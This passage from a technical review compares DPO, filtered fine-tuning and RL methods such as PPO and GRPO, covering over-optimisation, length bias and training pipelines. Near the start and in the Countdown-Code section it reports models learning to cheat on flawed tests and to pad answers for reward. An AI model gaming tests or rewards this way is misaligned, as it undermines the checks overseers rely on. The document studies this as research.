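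The programs contained no cheating, but half of the reasoning traces before them mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Training on this text apparently made the model more likely to think about passing tests and then to cheat. The result comes from only 146 training examples and one type of task, and an ordinary RAFT run wouldn't prompt the model to cheat. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after the same training. Still, a developer who checks filtered data should read the reasoning as well as the final answer.

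### Quality rises and falls under direct losses too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows much the same curve. In their paper on scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge loss (in its corrected form, with a reference model), and tried seven values of the KL coefficient $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four points during the first pass through the data and again at the end of it.

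For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with loose constraints peaked after a quarter of the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. The models had not yet seen any pair twice, so this decline wasn't ordinary overfitting from repetition.

The smallest model did worst, moving much further from its reference than the larger ones at the same settings and losing quality almost immediately. IPO declined least, with little or no loss of quality at 6.9 billion parameters. This fits its design, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. But Tang and colleagues found similar trade-off curves for different losses when they plotted quality against KL divergence. IPO's advantage may therefore be that it moves the model less at a given $\beta$, which a developer could also achieve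 by raising $\beta$ in DPO or stopping training sooner.

Gao and colleagues' formula for RL fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form they had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The curves show over-optimisation, but we can't tell from them whether DPO is more like RL or best-of-n.

Stopping training at the peak is hard because the usual training statistics don't show when it occurs. Among models of the same size, the win rate had no discernible relationship with the loss or with the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. With IPO, ranking accuracy correlated weakly with quality, but only because larger models did better on both. A developer therefore has to sample answers during training and have people or another model judge them.

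### Length as an easy exploit

Models commonly raise their scores by writing longer answers without improving them. Labellers often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, but a model can learn to write longer answers without adding information. Earlier work cited by Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO models kept writing longer answers after their true win rate had stopped improving.

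They measured this dependence by fitting a straight line between answer length and the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, using fresh answers to held-out prompts. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. It also explained more when a tight constraint kept the policy near its reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one held close to its reference, relies on the simplest feature that predicts preferences. Strong regularisation can therefore reduce the total drift while increasing the share of it that length explains.

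Penalising length changed the shape of the curve but didn't prevent the decline. In the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, the penalty may have made over-optimisation worse, and quality was lower than with standard DPO in part of the range. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also reports mixed results from a length penalty. On dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the penalty raised DPO's win rate from 81.8% to 83.9% when scored by a reward model, but lowered it from 71.1% to 58.0% when scored by GPT-4. Without human ratings, it is hard to say whether the penalty removed padding or useful detail.

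Online training doesn't correct for a bias in the reward model. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama on open-ended requests with a reward model that favoured long answers, the answers grew longer in both the online and the less frequently refreshed DPO runs. They therefore chose the checkpoint with the best reward after adjusting for length.

### Why the comparisons leave so much open

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to too few constraints. Let the vector $h$ contain the log ratio of policy to reference for every possible answer. Each comparison corresponds to a row $q$ with $+1$ for the preferred answer, $-1$ for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else, and the loss depends only on $\beta\, q \cdot h$. A dataset has far fewer rows than $h$ has entries, so many different policies have exactly the same loss.

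This freedom allows likelihood displacement. In DPO, the policy and the implicit reward are the same network, so any error in the reward outside the training data directly changes what the model writes.

The argument shows that the loss permits bad policies, but not whether or when training will produce one. Shared parameters rule out many of these policies and make others more likely. Still, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) supports the broader point by showing theoretically that over-optimisation can make both PPO and DPO need more data than necessary. It proposes χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

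Nguyen and colleagues examine how DPO keeps the policy close to the reference model. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately a reward for widening the gap between the two answers plus a penalty on the square of that gap. If the answers come from the current policy, the gradient of the penalty matches the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model. With old answers, the two gradients stop matching as the policy moves away from the reference model, so the penalty becomes unreliable when it is most needed.

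Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

with a cap to keep a few pairs from dominating. If the preferred answer has fallen by 10 nats and the rejected one by 17, the weight is $e^{-27}$, and training on that pair effectively stops.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their weighted loss on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a gold reward model. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO and most of its regularised variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The weighted loss kept improving or stayed level, and the policy settled about 30 nats from its reference. χPO also avoided the decline. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect of their weights to early stopping, which may account for most of the benefit. Unlike ordinary early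 stopping, the weighting doesn't need an outside judge to decide when to stop.

### Is it the algorithm or the signal?

The quality of the signal seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm, though the algorithm affects how quickly a flaw spreads. The clearest evidence is the second half of the *Countdown-Code* experiment. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO on the flawed test, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on o4-mini's filtered solutions, including the 1.2% that cheated. These models still cheated close to 0% of the time after fine-tuning, but several learned to cheat within 100 updates of the GRPO training that followed. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all.

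With the cheating solutions removed before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B almost never cheated after the same GRPO run and honestly solved about 78% of the problems. Reinforcement learning amplified the flaw far more than one round of filtered fine-tuning did, but a small correction to the data prevented this amplification. The experiment did not include repeated rounds of filtered fine-tuning, which would be a fairer comparison with GRPO's many updates.

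Direct comparisons of PPO and DPO have given conflicting results. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports that PPO over-optimised so severely that it did worse than DPO, with or without an added SFT term. But *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* found that online methods generally reached higher quality than offline ones at the same KL divergence, and a higher peak, although both eventually declined. A weak reward model or poorly tuned PPO could explain the first result, and neither result suggests that offline training inherently avoids over-optimisation.

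Kim and colleagues repeatedly trained a model with DPO against one reward model and saw no consistent sign of reward hacking. Their evidence was that the model's scores on general tests such as GSM8K and MMLU stayed roughly stable. But these tests mainly detect lost knowledge or skill, so a model could learn to write padded answers that the reward model scores highly without losing points on them.

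Lanchantin and colleagues saw a drop in mathematical skill and fixed it by changing the training signal. Online DPO on chat requests alone, scored by the reward model, lowered Llama's accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together, with a verifier for the mathematics, raised it to 57.3%. The AlpacaEval win rate was also slightly higher, at 65.6% compared with 62.8% for chat alone. Both runs used the same loss function, though some of the original drop may have been ordinary forgetting.

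Without a verifier, developers can update the reward model with new comparisons as the policy changes. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the true gain if the coefficients stay constant. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

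## How much performance is lost without reinforcement learning, and why?

Researchers who compared these methods with reinforcement learning report results ranging from a 0.2-point loss on mathematics to complete failure on programming contests. Much of this variation depends on whether a method keeps sampling its training answers from the current policy. Methods that do usually stay close to PPO or GRPO, while those that train on a fixed set of old answers usually fall behind.

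### PPO against DPO on dialogue, safety and code

In 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, while the developers of ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. Xu and colleagues suspected that the academic PPO runs were badly tuned. They trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems, and added three changes, one at a time, to a standard PPO set-up. The table shows the share of introductory problems the model solved within five attempts.

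| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| + rescaled advantages | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + a reference model that slowly follows the policy | 44.4% |

Anyone who stopped at the second row would have concluded that PPO makes a good model much worse. This is another reason to distrust the weak PPO baselines in the early papers on RAFT, ReST and Chain of Hindsight.

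The tuned version of PPO beat DPO on dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and scored the answers with a reward model they did not use in training. SFT scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's by 42% to 30%, and to iterative DPO's by 36% to 28%; the rest were ties.

On safety, the result depended heavily on how Xu and colleagues prepared DPO's data. Each pair in the SafeRLHF dataset has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. The table reports helpfulness relative to a model that the dataset's creators released.

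| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| + SFT on safe answers first | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| + removal of pairs with two unsafe answers | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| + removal of pairs with two safe answers | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after SFT on safe answers | +4.47 | 99.6% |

Better data raised DPO's safety rate by 40 points, leaving it four points behind PPO. Iterative DPO was as safe as PPO, but no version of DPO matched PPO in being both safe and helpful.

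The gap was widest on code. On the hardest APPS problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 3.9% after SFT, 3.7% after iterative DPO and 9.1% after PPO. PPO had no such advantage at 7 billion parameters, where SFT alone was slightly better at every level of difficulty. On CodeContests, a harder set, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems this way, the PPO model 22.4% and the iterative DPO model 3.2%. The DPO model wrote meaningless snippets and solved none.

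Not all of this is due to the DPO loss. The CodeContests pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, so DPO trained the model on text it had not written. Likelihood displacement can do the most damage in this setting, and one would expect it to produce meaningless code. On APPS, the pairs came from the model's own attempts, but when every attempt failed, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. On hard problems, the model could therefore lower the loss by learning to tell other people's programs from its own.

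Later results support this reading. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, DPO with regularly refreshed answers matched GRPO on mathematics and beat it on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended requests, GRPO scored 54.3, online DPO 50.4 and offline DPO 38.2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

### Filtered fine-tuning against GRPO on mathematics

Filtered fine-tuning comes closer to reinforcement learning than DPO did in Xu and colleagues' tests, at least when it samples often. Xiong and colleagues trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration they took 1,024 problems, sampled four answers to each from the current policy and checked them with a verifier. They tuned every method separately. The table gives average accuracy across Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench.

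| Training | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not tested |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Plain policy gradient | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT alone matched PPO on the larger model and was four points behind GRPO. Nearly two thirds of iterative DPO's shortfall against GRPO came from one benchmark, Minerva Math, so the average overstates how far it trailed on the others.

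RAFT++ closes almost all of the remaining gap by borrowing PPO's probability ratio $\rho_t$ and its clipping. It maximises

$$\min(\rho_t,\; 1+\epsilon)$$

averaged over the tokens of the correct answers. At the first step on each batch every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the same as in SFT. The upper limit is essential. With the ratio but no limit, the method did worse than ordinary RAFT.

RAFT++ therefore uses PPO's objective with an advantage of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and no value network. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is still reinforcement learning. Dropping RL lost four points in this experiment if RAFT++ counts as RL, and 0.2 points if it doesn't.

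### Why GRPO overtakes in the end

Xiong and colleagues blame GRPO's late lead on the loss of variety described earlier, which they measured by the policy's *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A policy that splits its probability evenly between two solutions has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which drops to 0.33 if the split shifts to 90% and 10%. Under RAFT++, entropy fell much faster than under GRPO, and progress slowed once entropy settled at a low level.

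This is consistent with the earlier result that, with fresh samples, discarding the failures leaves the average update unchanged, because discarding them still changes the noise around that average. Suppose a policy has two correct solutions to a problem, A and B, each with probability one half, and never fails. Four samples split two and two 38% of the time. In all other cases, RAFT trains on more copies of one solution than the other and makes that solution more likely. The next four samples come from this lopsided policy, and over many rounds the model drifts towards one of the two solutions, though neither is better. GRPO gives all four answers an advantage of zero, so the policy does not change. When some answers fail, GRPO also lowers their probability, which shifts probability back to everything else the model might write.

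Xiong and colleagues also raised the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Entropy fell less, and RAFT++ on Llama improved late in training, even though it still didn't learn from failures. At least part of the value of training on failures therefore seems to come from keeping the policy varied, and a developer can get some of that benefit by other means.

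Training on wrong answers can also do harm. Plain policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1 was worse than RAFT on Llama. When all four answers to a problem are wrong, it lowers the probability of all four without indicating what to write instead. Removing these problems gave the largest improvement of any change Xiong and colleagues tried, and they conclude that GRPO does well mainly because it ignores them. This can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting the mean reward also cancels the update when every answer is wrong, yet the version that did only this gained nothing and moved further from the initial model.

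### The same prompts, and a much larger gap

In October 2026, Chaudhry found a far larger difference in the experiment on synthetic counting problems. In a typical problem, the model must start from a range of integers, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median. The answer is always one integer, so a program can check it exactly.

Chaudhry compared filtered fine-tuning with GRPO using the same prompts, verifier and limit on answer length, and fixed the main hypotheses and success criterion before training began. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base three times with each method on each set of prompts. The table shows accuracy on 300 test problems when the model always chooses the most likely token. Before this training, the model scored 67.3%.

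| Training prompts | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| 73 that the model sometimes solves | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

The last row shows a test of whether GRPO's advantage comes only from ignoring prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. Chaudhry predicted that giving filtered fine-tuning only the remaining prompts would close most of the gap, but it closed none of it. GRPO also did no better with the selected prompts than with the mixed ones, as expected if it already ignores the rest. By the end of training on the mixed set, 61% to 70% of GRPO's groups of answers gave no training signal.

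Two control runs used GRPO with rewards that ignored whether the answer was correct. A random reward lowered accuracy to 47.7%, and a format reward, given for stating any final answer, produced 63.7%. Rewarding correct answers therefore matters, though each control was a single run. But when the models sampled their answers at random, the format reward raised average accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%. Filtered fine-tuning reached only 51.2% to 54.4% on this measure, so its gain could come largely from learning to finish and state an answer clearly. GRPO with the correctness reward reached 70.1% to 77.1%, too much for formatting alone to explain.

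Most of GRPO's improvement came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29.0% of these, and the GRPO models solved between 40.7% and 58.0%. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it did not make new problems solvable. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98.0% of the first 100 test problems and the GRPO models about 96%.

The GRPO models also wrote longer answers and more often hit the length limit, which Chaudhry counted as a failure. GRPO would still lead by at least six points on the main test if every cut-off answer from filtered fine-tuning were counted as correct. On a second test with longer problems, the GRPO models hit the limit on 20% to 55% of problems, so that comparison is weak evidence.

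The experiment covered only one artificial task and one small model. Its filter also didn't cap the number of correct answers kept per problem. A cap would have given hard problems a larger share of the training data and might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry didn't have the computing budget to test this.

### How often each method samples again

These two experiments look contradictory, but they tested different versions of filtered fine-tuning.

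| | Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ | Chaudhry, one round | Chaudhry, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | About 860,000 | 73 | 73 |
| Source of the answers | Current policy, every iteration | Untrained model, once | Latest policy, three times |
| Updates between fresh samples | A handful | 1,664 in total | About 650 |
| Points behind GRPO | 0.2 | 10.9 | 7.7 |

This fits the earlier argument that filtered fine-tuning follows the policy gradient only while its samples are fresh. After hundreds of updates on the same correct answers, the model is largely memorising them, and the discarded failures start to matter. In Xiong and colleagues' runs, the failures added little because the policy never changed much before it was tested again.

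The three-round run supports this explanation only weakly. It recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, but moving the same model to a different machine changed test accuracy by up to 2.3 points, and the run also took more training steps than the single round. The remaining 7.7 points have several causes. GRPO learned from failures, drew new samples 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate and generated more answers. Running filtered fine-tuning on the counting task with new samples at every step would show how much of this comes from fresh sampling, but nobody has published such a run.

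### In theory, the detour gains nothing

With a verifier, new samples help because each one gets a correct label that was not in the data before. It is less clear why they help in preference training. In classic RLHF, the reward model learns from a fixed set of human comparisons and then labels everything the policy writes, so its labels contain no new human judgements. Training a reward model may even lose some of the information in the comparisons. A loss that learns from the comparisons directly ought to do at least as well.

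Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make this precise. Take the simplest case, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. Suppose that the reward model can express exactly those rewards that have the form

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

for some policy $\pi$ that the language model can also express. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons then amounts to choosing the policy $\hat\pi$ whose log-probabilities explain them best. The reinforcement-learning step looks for the policy that maximises average reward plus entropy, and the solution is proportional to

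$$e^{r_{\hat\pi}(x,y)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x).$$

These numbers already add up to 1, so the reinforcement-learning step returns $\hat\pi$ itself. Minimizing a direct loss on the same comparisons would have produced the same policy in one stage. A second theorem extends the result to DPO with a reference model, provided that the network can represent the best policies.

The theorem assumes perfect optimisation, but it holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible answers. The earlier equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumed unlimited data, so small datasets could have explained the difference in practice. Under this theorem, the two procedures have the same solutions even on a small dataset.

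In practice, online and offline methods don't perform equally. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both methods so that only the data differed. The offline model trained on human comparisons. For the online model, they trained a reward model from the same starting model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post, and paired the summaries it scored best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online model's summaries were better by a clear margin. Even a finished offline DPO model improved after a round of online training, without any new human data. The difference was 10 to 12 points of win rate, and it stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the dataset.

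### Explanations that don't fit

Swamy and colleagues went through five explanations for the gap.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model that saw only the old comparisons |
| Offline losses fail to keep the policy near its reference | Adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap, and SimPO works well with no reference model |
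| Extra samples make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still helped when all the comparisons came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They do, but they are also better on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

The fourth test is fairly convincing, but the other evidence is weaker. The objection to the first explanation concerns only information, and a real training run is also limited by computation. A reward model may give low scores to a certain kind of answer, but the policy doesn't benefit until it writes such an answer and gets the low score. As for the second, a penalty that closes part of the gap is evidence that the reference model explains part of it. The third test shows that additional samples eventually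 stop helping, but the first ones may still help. Swamy and colleagues accept that these factors may contribute and argue only that they can't explain the whole gap.

The most useful finding, in the fifth row, comes from comparing three kinds of reward model with the same underlying network. The first had a separate output layer that gave each answer a single score, the second used the policy's log-probabilities as the score, and the third used DPO's implicit reward. The first predicted held-out human choices best and the third worst. The order was the same when each model had to pick the best of many new summaries.

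### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

One proposed explanation for the loss is that a model that judges text well is simpler than one that writes it well. For example, checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while producing a route requires a policy to know the right direction at every junction.

The same holds for text. A reward model gives one score to a finished summary. A policy has to choose the first word, and the right probability for that word depends on every summary that could follow. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next token, the ideal policy makes $a$ likely in proportion to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

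$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ starting with } s,\,a} e^{r(x,y)}.$$

Computing $Q$, the value of each possible next token, from the reward requires summing over all possible endings of the response, which is the hard part of reinforcement learning. DPO avoids this computation, but because its reward is built from next-token probabilities, it has to learn $Q$ directly from a limited set of comparisons.

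Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they could represent both. In RLHF, the reward model would then learn a simple reward that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning would find the best policy for that reward. The search would therefore cover only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline methods search all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that an offline method with the same restriction would find the same policy as RLHF, under assumptions about what each model can express. The only known way to impose this restriction is to train a reward model first.

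If this account is right, online training should stop helping where judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In one, the summaries were only two words long, which left little planning to do, and online training added at most about one percentage point. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human summary. A judge for this score has to know that summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training did not improve the score, but a second pass of offline DPO still raised it slightly, so the model had not reached its ceiling.

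Both results matched the predictions, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers much more of what the policy might write, and the coverage problem nearly disappears. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had no access to the reference summary for a new post, so its labels were probably poor. Online training on poor labels shouldn't help, whichever explanation is correct.

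Judging these summaries also doesn't seem to take much capacity, which supports their account more directly. Reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at choosing the best of several summaries as reward models of the same size, and much larger ones were no better.

### Giving an offline loss a better judge

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai also attribute much of the gap to the separate reward model, which they call an explicit preference model. They then ask whether an offline method can use such a model without sampling new answers.

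Their method is called DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation). It first fits an explicit model to the comparisons, which gives a probability $\hat p$ that the preferred answer really is better. It then trains the policy on the original pairs, with the target

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

in place of DPO's target of 1. If $p_\theta$ is the probability implied by the policy's own implicit reward, the loss is

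$$-\,t \log p_\theta - (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, while $\alpha = 0$ makes the targets work like the graded labels described earlier. If $\hat p = 0.8$, the best implicit-reward margin is then $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, whereas DPO would keep widening the margin.

To measure the effect, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences and trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on single-turn conversations from Anthropic's dataset. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, with eight new answers per prompt. The table shows the average win rate against the SFT model's answers and the dataset's preferred answers.

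| Method | Judge | Win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | Explicit model | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | The policy's own implicit reward | 66.8% | not given |
| Iterative DPO | Explicit model | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |
| Iterative DP3O | Explicit model | 74.3% | not given |

These results divide the gap between offline and online training more cleanly than any others available. Iterating with the policy as its own judge gained 3.5 points over DPO. Replacing that judge with an explicit model, trained on the same comparisons, gained another 5.9. DP3O, which has the better judge but no new answers, closed about half of the gap in a little over half the time. On these numbers, closing the whole gap takes both the better judge and new answers.

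DP3O's softer targets helped because they distinguish clear pairs from doubtful ones, not simply because they stop the policy from moving too far. Softening every label by the same amount should also limit that movement, but two variants of DPO that do this did worse than plain DPO, at 54.7% and 58.3%. Taking the probabilities from an implicit model also gave worse results than taking them from an explicit one.

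The judge's accuracy also matters. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, iterative DPO fell to 54.4% and DP3O to 59.6%. At 45%, when the labels are barely better than chance, iterative DPO scored 11.3%, far below the 37.6% of offline DPO, which doesn't query the judge during training.

The improvement was smaller on larger models. DP3O raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B, and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B. The controlled test may also favor explicit reward models, because the true preferences came from an explicit reward model with the same kind of output.

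### What would separate the accounts

Swamy and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues agree that a separate reward model learns more from the same comparisons than DPO's implicit reward does, and that this accounts for much of the advantage of online training. They differ on the reason. For Swamy and colleagues it lies in the task, because judging is simpler than writing. Zhang and colleagues put more weight on the form of the model. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, an explicit reward model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters, while an implicit one uses the layer that predicts the next token, with 103 million. In their theory, the error of a fitted preference model is bounded by

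$$\frac{2\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of functions that the model could have learned, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. A more flexible model needs more data for the same guarantee.

They tested this flexibility by training both kinds of model on comparisons with random labels. The implicit model memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit one stayed at chance. This shows how readily each kind fits noise under one training recipe, but not that the explicit model can't memorise random labels, because it also has over a billion adjustable parameters below its output layer.

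*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) offers a third explanation. It finds that implicit reward models rely more on superficial features of the wording than explicit ones do, and therefore often do worse when the wording changes. It also gives evidence against the idea that implicit reward models do worse because they must generate responses as well as score them, which challenges Swamy and colleagues' explanation.

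Collecting more comparisons wouldn't decide between the first two accounts, since the gap should shrink under both. Giving an explicit reward model a very large output layer might help decide. If flexibility is the problem, the model should lose its advantage, but the account based on the task gives no reason to expect this. The two-word summaries would make another good test. They are about as easy to write as to judge, so on Swamy and colleagues' account the explicit and implicit judges should be equally good. If the implicit judge still did worse on summaries reworded with synonyms, reliance on wording would be the better explanation.

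None of these explanations applies to the counting problems or the mathematics runs, where both methods used the same verifier and neither had to learn to judge answers.

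## Where are these methods used in current training pipelines?

Developers can usually combine these methods with reinforcement learning (RL). Most of the pipelines they have published since 2022 use filtered fine-tuning and direct preference losses before, between or after the RL runs, as stages that need less compute.

### From FeedME to Llama 3

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, one of its main commercial models in 2022, without reinforcement learning. The method, called FeedME, was supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. This is filtered fine-tuning with people as the filter instead of a reward model. OpenAI's best-known paper of the time described PPO, so outsiders assumed that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF, and at least one researcher blamed RLHF for the model's narrow range of answers. OpenAI later corrected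 this in its index of models. It did use PPO and a reward model for the successor, text-davinci-003, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains.

Meta combined reward-filtered fine-tuning with PPO to train Llama 2's chat models in 2023. It trained them in five rounds as new human comparisons came in. The first four rounds used only filtered fine-tuning, and the fifth added PPO. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for the filter, and Meta trained the smaller models on the best of those answers.

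Meta stopped using PPO when it trained Llama 3 in 2024. In each of six rounds, it typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, ran SFT on the kept answers and then ran DPO on human comparisons. Meta reported that DPO needed less computation than PPO at this scale and followed instructions better. It used $\beta = 0.1$ and made two changes to keep DPO stable. It excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, from the loss, and it added an SFT term on the preferred answer with a weight of 0.2, which is one of the remedies for likelihood displacement.

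### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases its training data and the model from each stage, so its pipelines best show what each stage contributes. Its 2024 Tülu 3 recipe used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL) with a verifier. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) followed this recipe and found consistent gains from the last stage. By October 2026, *WildTrace* (2026) listed SFT, DPO and RL as the typical ingredients of post-training.

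*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used the same order for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The "Think" models write out long reasoning before answering, and the "Instruct" models answer directly. The table gives the data for the 32-billion-parameter Think model.

| Stage | Amount of data | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, two passes | 2.25 million examples | Mostly other reasoning models, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
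| DPO, one pass | 200,000 pairs | A large and a small Qwen3 model |
| RL with a variant of GRPO | 105,000 prompts | The policy itself |

Ettinger and colleagues built their DPO pairs by giving each prompt to two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. They treated the larger model's answer as the preferred one without comparing the two. The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which argues that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

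Ettinger and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the preferred answers lowered all ten scores and brought the average down to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, paired with the smaller Qwen3 model's answers, raised the average to 72.9. They suspect that the model had already seen better examples during SFT and had nothing left to gain from imitation. That is a little surprising, because the larger Qwen3 model averages 83.2 on these benchmarks.

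Training on other models' answers went badly in Xu and colleagues' DPO runs on programming contests. It worked here probably in part because of the size of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers. For the Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 pick the preferred answer from several written by mostly strong models. These pairs gave no improvement over an older dataset until the team always included an answer from a weak model and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of similar answers cause the most displacement. Ettinger and colleagues also tuned the amount of DPO data, because stopping early gave better results.

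The next table shows benchmark results for the two 32-billion-parameter models across the training stages. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The RL run for Think took 750 steps, and Ai2 later extended it to 2,300.

| Model and stage | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
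| Think, SFT | 66.2 | 75.8 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| Think, DPO | 70.7 | 81.9 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| Think, RL | 72.5 | 83.5 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| Think, longer RL | 78.1 | 83.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Instruct, SFT | 8.2 | 35.4 | 29.7 | 42.2 |
| Instruct, DPO | 23.3 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 69.7 |
| Instruct, RL | 57.9 | 54.7 | 39.7 | 59.8 |

### Who teaches style, and who teaches mathematics?

The Olmo results only roughly support the usual description, in which DPO handles style and preference while RL handles tasks that a program can check. DPO gave the largest gains on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, and RL gave the largest gains on AIME for Instruct and on IFBench for Think. But DPO also gave most of the improvement in programming. The Qwen3 pairs differ in ability as well as in manner, so a model can learn both from them.

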